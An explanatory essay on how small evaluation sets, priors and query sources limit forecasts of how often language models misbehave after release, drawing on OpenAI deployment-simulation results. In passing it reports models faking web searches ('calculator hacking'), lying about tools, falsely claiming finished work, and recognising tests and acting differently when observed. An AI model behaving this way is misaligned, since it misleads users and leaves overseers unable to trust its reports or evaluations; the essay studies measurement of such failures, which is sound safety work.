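# How the choice of evaluation set and chance limit forecasts of AI deployment risk

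## From a small test to a forecast for deployment

Before releasing a language model, a developer tests it for unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon or lying to a user about having run a search. The developer wants to use the results to forecast deployment risk, meaning how often the model will misbehave across all its users or how bad the worst case will be. This forecast is hard to make, mainly because the test is tiny compared with the model's use after release.

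*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) audited eight public safety test sets, ranging from 250 to 2,100 prompts. By July 2025, ChatGPT was receiving about 18 billion messages a week, and a year later CTV News reported that its maker, OpenAI, had more than a billion active users. Developers can run much larger tests in private. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, but that is still a small fraction of one week's traffic.

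Suppose one output in a million is a failure, meaning that it shows the behaviour the developer is worried about. In a test of 1,000 queries, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000, or about 0.1%. In a deployment of ten million queries, the developer should expect around ten failures, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. So the developer will almost certainly see no failures in the test and then at least one in deployment. A test with no failures does put an upper limit on the failure rate, but here the limit is far too high to help, because a model with this flaw passes 99.9% of the time, almost as often as a model without it, which always passes.

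Larger tests can catch rarer failures, but they will probably still miss any that are rare enough. Williams and colleagues point out that if a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million will probably miss it (the chance of catching it is a little under 10%). *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example of a rarer failure, in which one prompt in a hundred million gets a chat model to comply with something it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion deployment prompts would include about a hundred.

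### One query, many possible outputs

A query here is one input to the model, including any earlier conversation sent with it. The *m* queries in the test make up the evaluation set. The *n* queries the model answers after release make up the deployment, and *n* is usually far larger than *m*.

A language model can respond differently to the same query each time, because it picks each fragment of text at random, weighted by probabilities it computes. It might refuse nine times and answer fully the tenth. Each response is one sampled output.

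A judge, which may be a person but is often another model, then decides which outputs count as failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would have given the same model an equal or higher failure rate. Williams and colleagues deal with this by freezing the judge's instructions before release and using the same ones afterwards. They are therefore forecasting how often a particular judge will flag the model's outputs, and they acknowledge that the judge may be imperfect.

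The central quantity is the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the chance that one sampled output to it is a failure. The term comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic. Their paper, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, introduced the method of extrapolating from the riskiest test queries to a much larger deployment. A single output shows only whether the model failed on that attempt. The elicitation probability also distinguishes a query that would produce a failure once in a hundred attempts from one that would do so once in a million, even if the model refused both in the test.

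Testing one output per request can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the most likely next fragment of text, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 outputs per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Some of that increase could come from the judge's mistakes, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe output in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests as harmful. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so errors that frequent are unlikely to explain the whole increase. Most of the requests that looked safe in the single-output test probably had elicitation probabilities that were small but above zero.

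The tail is the small share of queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and it often accounts for much of a deployment's risk.

### Four things to forecast

"How risky is this model?" can mean at least four things. As an invented example, suppose a deployment has five queries with elicitation probabilities 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.40, which we call *p*₁ to *p*ₙ.

| Quantity | Meaning | Formula | Value for the five queries |
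|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Share of outputs that are failures, on average | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n* | 0.50 / 5 = 10% |
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among the queries | max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) | 40% |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries above a chosen threshold τ | (number of queries with *p*ᵢ > τ) / *n* | 1 / 5 = 20%, for τ = 0.1 |
| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once | 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ) | 1 − (1 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.93 × 0.60) ≈ 46% |

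Williams and colleagues forecast the failure rate, which they call prevalence. Jones and colleagues forecast the other three. Behaviour frequency means little without its threshold, since lowering τ to 0.05 doubles the figure in the table to 40%. The failure rate is an average over what the model might do, so the share of failures observed in a small sample can differ from it. Five outputs would contain half a failure on average, but in about 54% of runs they would contain none, and the observed share would be zero. Over billions of queries, the observed share settles close to the average unless failures are so rare that only a handful occur.

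Two models can have the same value for one of these quantities and very different values for another. For example, both could have the earlier failure rate of one in a million, but model A has an elicitation probability of one in a million on every query, while model B always fails on one query in a million and never on the rest. Ten million queries will produce around ten failures from either model, but the worst-query risk is one in a million for A and 100% for B if any of the bad queries arrives. This difference hardly matters for a harm like occasional rudeness, but it matters a great deal if the failure is a recipe for a weapon, because a person who finds one of B's bad queries gets the recipe every time but would need about a million attempts on A.

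Model A also shows why a low worst-query risk is not reassuring on its own. In experiments, Jones and colleagues found deployments in which every query was unlikely to cause a failure but at least one failure was likely, because small chances add up over many queries. They care about this case because, for the most serious harms, a single failure may be catastrophic.

Published results do not always make clear which quantity they refer to. Kaur gives an example from the model card (the safety and performance document that accompanies a release) for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card reports harmful responses in 4 cases out of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones. If each of the four prompts had between one and five harmful responses, the failure rate over outputs was between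 0.24% and 1.2%. A deployment forecast would need this rate over outputs, because outputs are what users receive.

### Where chance comes in

The queries in a pre-release evaluation set depend on chance, so another 1,000 queries from the same source would have given a somewhat different forecast, and sometimes a very different one. Suppose one query in 5,000 reliably makes the model fail and the rest never do. About 82% of random 1,000-query tests would contain none of the failure-causing queries, and the developer would estimate a failure rate of zero. Most of the other tests would contain exactly one, and the developer would estimate a rate five times too high. The estimates would be right on average, but no single test of that size could give the true rate.

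Which queries users send after release, and which output the model samples for each, depend partly on chance, and a better test can't remove that uncertainty. Suppose a developer knows that the failure rate is exactly one in ten million and expects exactly ten million queries. The developer still can't say whether a failure will happen, because there is a 37% chance of no failure, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more.

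The forecast is uncertain because it depends on which queries are chosen for evaluation, and a larger evaluation set reduces that uncertainty. Even when the forecast is right, the outcome still depends on which queries arrive in deployment and which outputs are sampled, and more testing doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

Worst-query risk is random because it depends on which queries arrive. It doesn't depend on which outputs the model samples, since it is the highest elicitation probability among the queries, whether or not a failure follows. Jones and colleagues therefore split their pool of generated queries into as many separate pairs of evaluation and deployment sets as it allowed, and made a new forecast for each pair. They forecast the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, which is a fixed number close to the random worst-query risk.

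*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies a standard method to ordinary benchmarks to separate the randomness that comes from queries from the randomness that comes from outputs. If a developer picks one of the five invented queries at random, samples one output, and records 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the variance of that record is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Of this, 0.023 comes from differences between the queries (the variance of the *p*ᵢ) and 0.067 from the random sampling of outputs (the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)). During a test, the developer can reduce the 0.067 by averaging over many outputs per query, but the 0.023 only by adding more queries.

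The split of variance between queries and outputs can be very different for rare failures. With model A, all the variance comes from the outputs, so a developer who sampled 1,000 outputs for each of 1,000 queries could expect to see about one failure. With model B, all the variance comes from the queries, so resampling the same 1,000 queries would almost certainly waste money.

Jones and colleagues acknowledged that their forecasts can be sensitive to the specific evaluation set and that "deployment risks themselves are stochastic". Their main technique, the Gumbel-tail method, extends a straight line through only the ten highest scores in the test, so a few unusual queries can tilt the line. They left uncertainty estimates to later work.

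### Queries from the wrong population

Everything so far assumes that the evaluation queries and the deployment queries come from the same population, which is often untrue. Suppose that half the queries in a test are attempts to trick the model into a harmful answer, that 2% of these succeed, and that the model never fails otherwise. The measured failure rate is 1%. If such attempts make up one query in a thousand after release, the true rate is 0.002%, and the forecast is 500 times too high. This error is due to bias rather than chance, so a larger test with the same mix of queries would measure the 1% more precisely without correcting the forecast.

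Bias can also make a forecast too low, by any amount. Kaur describes an extreme case in which all the failures come from a kind of query that users send constantly but the test almost never includes. A test with no failures then places no bound on the failure rate in deployment. The test is evidence about deployment only under some assumption that links the test queries to the queries users send.

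Kaur checked how close that link is by comparing the wording of two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is good evidence that the two sets do not represent ordinary chat, but little evidence about whether they represent real attacks, which their designers meant them to do. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

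Forecasts do seem to be more accurate when the evaluation data better match deployment. The rates that Williams and colleagues forecast from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. The factor was 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Old public chats were therefore worse but still useful, at least for a chat product whose users still ask broadly similar things.

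Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same population, and they do not study what happens when that population shifts. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest building evaluation sets from earlier usage or a small beta test. The assumption looks weakest for deliberate misuse, because attackers can change their queries once they see what the model refuses.

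## What a test with no failures can show

Suppose a developer draws *m* queries at random from those that users will send and samples one output for each, and the judge flags none of the outputs. A model that failed often would probably have failed at least once, so the failure rate, *p*, is probably low. The developer can calculate an upper limit on *p* from this result without assuming anything about which queries cause failures or how high their elicitation probabilities are.

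Each trial is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all *m* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The limit is the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*m* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *m* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*m*. Statisticians call this estimate the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for interpreting published complication rates of zero in groups of more than 30 patients.

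The exact formula is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, the failure rate at which a test would have a 5% chance of producing the observed number of failures or fewer.

| Clean trials (*m*) | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound | Expected failures in ten million queries, if the true rate equals the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.994% | about 99,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% | about 9,980 |
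| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0002996% | about 30 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a test with no failures can't establish whether it is. The 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true rate is, at most 5% of tests would give a bound below it. The probability that this model's failure rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

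### How often a flawed model passes

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known flaw passes, which Kaur calls false certification. StrongREJECT is a public set of 313 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of such requests would pass the set 73.1% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% would require about 3,000 prompts. The largest of the eight sets in Kaur's audit has 2,100, and the same model would still pass it 12.2% of the time.

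The public sets work well for more common failures. If the harm rate is 1%, 299 prompts bring the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight sets are that large. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and asks developers to publish the upper bound on the harm rate that a clean result supports. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, that bound is 0.57%, or one in 174.

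Kaur also looks at how well a clean test distinguishes a model from one that fails half as often. A model with a 0.5% failure rate is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts as a model with a 1% rate. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the better model is only about 1.3 times as likely to do so. So a clean test of this size can't support a developer's claim to have halved a rare failure rate.

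### From a bound to a prediction

To find the chance that the next *n* queries will produce no failure, the developer has to average that chance over all the failure rates the model might have, weighting each rate by how plausible it is. A bound on the failure rate isn't enough. The weights before the test are called the prior.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Averaged over those rates, the chance of *m* clean trials is the integral of (1 − *p*)^*m*, which is 1/(*m* + 1). The chance of *m* + *n* clean trials is 1/(*m* + *n* + 1) by the same reasoning. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of *n* more clean trials after *m* clean ones:

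(*m* + 1) / (*m* + *n* + 1)

When *n* = *m*, the chance of a clean deployment is almost exactly one half, so a developer who has seen 1,000 clean trials should give even odds to a failure in the next 1,000. When *n* = 1,000*m*, the chance is about 0.1%.

These answers depend heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *Natural Induction*, show that with this prior the answer is roughly √(*m*/(*m* + *n*)), which is 0.71 when *n* = *m*. They also follow another of Harold Jeffreys's suggestions and reserve half of the prior probability for the case in which no trial ever fails. The table applies their formulas to a test of 1,000 clean trials.

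| Prior | Chance that 1,000 more are clean | Chance that 1,000,000 more are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys | 71% | 3.2% |
| Half on "no failures at all", the rest spread as in the Jeffreys prior | 99.5% | 98.3% |

The test result is the same in every row, so the difference between 0.1% and 98.3% comes entirely from what the developer assumed beforehand.

None of the three is obviously right for a language model. The first two assign a 50% chance to a failure rate above 50%, which nobody believes about a model that is nearly ready for release. The third is hard to defend if it means a rate of exactly zero, because a model that picks its words at random has some small chance of producing almost any text. But a rate of one in a trillion would have nearly the same effect as zero over a million queries, and 1,000 trials without a failure don't show how plausible such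 a rate is.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend building the prior from real knowledge. In their example, a dye that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye, which is 12 times the old dye's rate. They instead use a prior with an average of 0.15%, the old rate, and a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the expected rate falls from 0.15% to 0.022%, and the 95% limit falls from 0.75% to 0.11%.

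An AI developer could do the same with the measured failure rate of an earlier model. But even this careful prior strongly affects the result. The old dye would have produced 167 clean patients in a row about 78% of the time, so the data are weak evidence of an improvement. The expected rate still fell sevenfold, because the fitted prior put most of its weight on rates very close to zero and a little on high ones, and the clean patients made the high ones implausible. The method also assumes that the new product resembles the old one, but a new round of training can give a model failures that its predecessor didn't have.

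### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers reached this limit decades ago with flight-control software. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

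Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such software. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers testing one copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they should still expect to wait 114 years.

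Butler and Finelli also checked whether extrapolation could shorten the test. Programmers who fix each bug as it appears can plot how the failure rate falls and extend the trend. They did this for a program in which six fixes had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

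Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, with a flat prior, a program that has run for some number of hours without failing has a 50% chance of running that long again, which matches the result for *n* = *m* above. They then asked what an engineer would have to believe before a test of only 1,000 hours to conclude, if the program didn't fail, that it had an even chance of lasting a million more. In one of their examples, the engineer had to believe before the test that there was already a 45.8% chance of this, so the test raised the probability by only about four percentage points. They concluded that better statistics would not solve this, because "the problem is in the paucity of evidence".

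Language models are easier to test in one respect, because developers can run many queries in parallel instead of waiting for real time to pass. Butler and Finelli found that fast testing could work for a system that rarely receives inputs. If the system receives one input a day in use and can be tested on ten a second, their million-year test takes 1.32 years. But users of a popular chat product send queries faster than its developer can afford to test them.

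### Clean tests of multi-step tasks

An AI agent carries out tasks over many steps, and its developer hopes it can't complete some of them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks made up of milestones that the agent must pass in order. The evaluators prepare a starting point just before each milestone and run the agent from there several times. The test is clean if the agent doesn't pass a milestone in any run.

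They reanalysed a published test from 2024, in which two older Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each made ten attempts at each of four milestones and never passed one. They asked how many attempts an agent could make after release before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every unsuccessful attempt sends the agent back to the start, the 40 unsuccessful test attempts support a limit of 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the limit is only 10, because it can pass the milestones one at a time instead of needing four successes in a row.

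Splitting the task into milestones lets a small test put a much lower limit on the chance of completion. At the same confidence, 40 clean runs of the whole task would put that limit at 8.8% per run. Ten clean runs at each of four milestones put it at about 0.006%, because the four chances multiply.

That gain of more than a thousandfold depends on an assumption that the test doesn't check, which is that at every milestone, the agent's chance of success in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a common cause can make this assumption false. Suppose that every attempt succeeds in the 1% of deployments where some hidden condition holds, and none succeeds in the rest. Separate tests of two milestones would find a 1% chance of success at each. Multiplying these would give a one in 10,000 chance of passing both, when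 the true chance is 1%.

### Near-duplicate prompts

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances for another. Trials are independent if the developer draws each query separately from real traffic, even if many of the queries are alike, because queries in deployment will be alike in the same way. They aren't independent if the developer writes one prompt and then 24 variations of it, because a model that handles the first safely will probably handle the others safely too.

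Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides *m* by 1 + (*c* − 1)ρ, where *c* is the average number of prompts in a family of variations and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test of 3,000 prompts then gives about as much information as 880 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

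If the results within each family are always identical, the 3,000 prompts give only as much information as 120 independent prompts, one for each family. A model that fails on 0.1% of families would pass this test 89% of the time, compared with 5% for a test of 3,000 independent prompts. The correction is only approximate for intermediate correlations, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly. Sampling many outputs for one query has the same problem, because the extra outputs give no information about other queries.

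Testing with human attackers raises a similar problem. When an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each to the model's last reply, Kaur counts the whole attempt as one trial. A hundred unsuccessful prompts of this kind don't support the same bound as a hundred independent ones.

### More tests or an assumption about the tail

A developer could rely on clean tests alone if they included enough independent queries, but developers usually can't run that many. If 30 million queries produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in ten million. At that rate, as in the earlier example, a deployment of ten million queries would still be more likely than not to include a failure. To be 95% sure of a deployment with no failures under the uniform prior, the developer needs a clean test about 19 times as large as the deployment. For one week of ChatGPT's traffic in July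 2025, that is about 340 billion queries. Under the Jeffreys prior, the test needs to be about nine times as large as the deployment.

Knowledge of how a system works can replace some of these tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines random testing with automated proofs about ordinary programs. In its example, a proof covers the 99.43% of inputs on which a fault can't occur, so each test on the rest is 176 times as informative as a test on a random input. On programs whose failures are concentrated in this way, the method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. A language model doesn't have readable branches that separate safe inputs from risky ones, so a developer can't easily prove that a whole class of queries is safe.

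Skilled attackers are another possible source of stronger evidence. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign would be as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure in a test to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But the developer would have to know both of the campaign's success rates, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never report even the rate for unsafe models.

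The remaining option is to get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability instead of only counting failures. The highest of these probabilities may show how quickly the risk grows with the number of queries, and the developer can extend that pattern to a much larger deployment. Jones and colleagues took this approach. It assumes that the riskiest queries in deployment continue the pattern in the test, which a clean test can't confirm. Model B from the earlier example fails on only one query in a million, so a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly show an elicitation probability of zero for every one, and the developer would have no pattern to extend.

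## Choosing the queries for the evaluation set

How closely the test queries match the ones users will send depends on their source. A developer can write queries by hand, generate them with a model, collect queries that made earlier models fail, download public chat logs, or reuse recent conversations from its own product, known as production conversations.

| Source | Over-represents | Under-represents |
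|---|---|---|
| Hand-written or synthetic prompts | Harms the designers had in mind | Ordinary use, and failures nobody predicted |
| Prompts that made earlier models fail | Hard cases, especially the weak points of older models | Ordinary use, and weak points that are new |
| Public chat logs | Short, older chats by people who agreed to publish them | Sensitive chats, and long tasks that use tools |
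| Recent production conversations | Habits that users formed with the previous model | Very rare failures, and uses that only the new model makes possible |

### Prompts built to cause failures

Evaluators have to write the harmful requests that are too rare to turn up in a random sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) still recommends targeted tests for rare and severe harms. Such tests are much less useful for forecasting how often a failure will happen, because their designers decide how often each kind of request appears. The tests also can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for.

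OpenAI built an evaluation set called Challenging Prompts from conversations in which its existing models gave poor answers. Although these prompts come from real users, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, warns that error rates on the set don't represent average traffic.

The distortion is large and differs a lot between categories. Williams and colleagues give both test rates and measured ChatGPT rates for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. On Challenging Prompts, it produced disallowed graphic violence 16.9% of the time and disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time. In ChatGPT, the rates were 0.014% and 0.11%. The test rate was therefore about 1,200 times the ChatGPT rate for violence and about 60 times for sexual content. Violence was also the more common of the two in the test, but the less common in ChatGPT. Some of the gap may come from extra safeguards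 that run in ChatGPT but not in the test. Either way, a developer converting test scores into deployment rates would need a separate conversion for each category.

Choosing prompts because an old model failed on them also makes the new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on one query in 1,000, but on unrelated queries. If the developer builds a test from the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails about once in 1,000. The new model looks a thousand times safer even though the two are equally safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a version of this problem. In one test, OpenAI's two older models refused fewer harmful requests than Astra did. OpenAI says it expected this because the attack prompts were written to beat earlier models.

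### Replaying recent conversations

Williams and colleagues take a different approach, which they call deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and have the unreleased model write a new reply to replace the older model's. A judge (GPT-5 Thinking) checks the new reply for 20 categories of failure, and the share of replies it flags in a category is the forecast for that category. Eleven of the categories cover harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as a false claim to have finished a task.

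The study's 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers forecast failure rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by replaying conversations from each model's predecessor. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the measured rates and made the others in retrospect. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across all the forecasts. Forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some failures are always far more common than others.

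For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Nine of the harmful-content categories also have Challenging Prompts, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of them, the measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

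In these 13 cases, the two methods disagreed only five times. The simulation was right each time, but the five cases cover just two categories, extremism (three cases) and help with violent crime (two). None of the four models failed on any extremism prompt in the Challenging Prompts set, so that set predicted no change at each release, which counts as wrong. The simulated extremism rates were between 0.7 and 1.9 per 100,000 replies, so a few flagged replies probably decided those three results. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

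From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts rose in all eight categories that had any failures, while the rate in ChatGPT rose in four and fell in four. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the test rate fell in all eight, while the ChatGPT rate fell in five and rose in three. The hard prompts may mostly measure how firmly a model refuses difficult requests in general, which is a poor guide to any one category.

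The simulation did less well against a much simpler method, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation's forecast was better for only 11 of the 20 categories, partly because many failure rates barely changed between the two models.

Replaying conversations can also reveal failures that nobody has defined yet. GPT-5.1 introduced one that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of the replayed conversations would have caught this before release, even though the model in the original conversations didn't do it. They call this limited evidence because it's a single case of a fairly common behaviour. It was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, so it was probably the easiest to find.

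Even production conversations are a filtered sample. The study covers only users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and it leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. People may well prefer a temporary chat for the requests they'd least like anyone to see. The researchers applied the same filters to the conversations they used to check the forecasts, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well the forecasts work for the excluded conversations.

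The replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### Old public chats

Outside researchers can't usually see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested the public WildChat collection as a substitute. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sampled the million conversations that resulted. About 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

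Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of the three newer models. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent production conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

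Some forecasts were also much further off than the average. When Sheahan and Carroll ran the same test on five OpenAI models, 5% of the WildChat forecasts differed from the measured rate by more than a factor of about 11.

The forecasts were worst for six categories of failure that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. These include calculator hacking, lying about tools and false claims of finished work. Errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the rest. That seems hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6× across all the misalignment categories, but they probably calculated the 37 from raw ratios, which become enormous when a category has almost no flagged replies. A second measure, which allows for sampling noise, also gave significantly larger errors for the six. The larger errors make sense because a model has few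 chances to misreport what it did with a tool in a two-message chat from 2023.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't read the model's private reasoning before it answers. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the judge, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but the error for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled. When an answer sounds confident, a judge often needs the reasoning to tell that the model was uncertain.

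Public chats look more useful for ranking very different models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models, even though the WildChat prompts came from old, everyday chats.

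Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why the rankings agree. Everyday chats might provide some evidence of how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score might depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as poor refusals and made-up facts, in which case the agreement is little evidence about serious misbehaviour. Either way, the order of the models survived a drastic change of queries, while the failure rates in the earlier comparison with Challenging Prompts did not.

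### Tests that a model can recognise

A test can contain the right kinds of request and still mislead if the model can tell that it's a test. A model that behaves better under observation will fail more often after release than forecast. A model might also act carelessly because it thinks nothing in the test is real, which would make the forecast failure rate too high.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by giving complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each was real use or an evaluation. They also had a monitor search the model's reasoning for metagaming, their term for thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee it.

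| Source of conversations | Detector's answer was "evaluation" | Reasoning included metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms on real conversations involved people who were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

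Being able to spot tests doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in them. The detector also classified nearly all the problems from a school mathematics competition as tests, and there is little reason to think a model would behave differently there. There is some evidence of an effect in tests of alignment, which look for behaviour such as deception and cheating. A monitor rated how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 50.5 and 72.7 for the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.08 for real conversations. But the monitor only interpreted what the model wrote. An experiment that removed the clues that it was being tested and measured the change in behaviour would be more convincing.

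As models improve, replaying real conversations may become less effective at keeping them from recognizing an evaluation. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with two newer models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 9.6% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8%. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but the comparison isn't exact because a mixture of models produced that traffic.

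Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on these tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model mentioned an evaluation, Astra received about 57% fewer, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't seem to explain its better result. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down, and the same report found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

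### Right queries, wrong environment

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could replay real GPT-5.4 conversations with the same model to check how much of their error came from the queries. The model and the queries in this replay both matched real use, so apart from chance, any remaining gap from the measured rate came from the test environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. They then compared this replay with their original one, in which GPT-5.4 had answered queries from GPT-5.2 conversations. Both replays used the same model and environment, so the gap between them came from the queries.

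The table gives some of the original forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Forecast | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

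The forecast for lying about tools was a success because the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple from GPT-5.2's 65.0. The worst miss was calculator hacking. The forecast implied that this behaviour would almost disappear, but its rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0.

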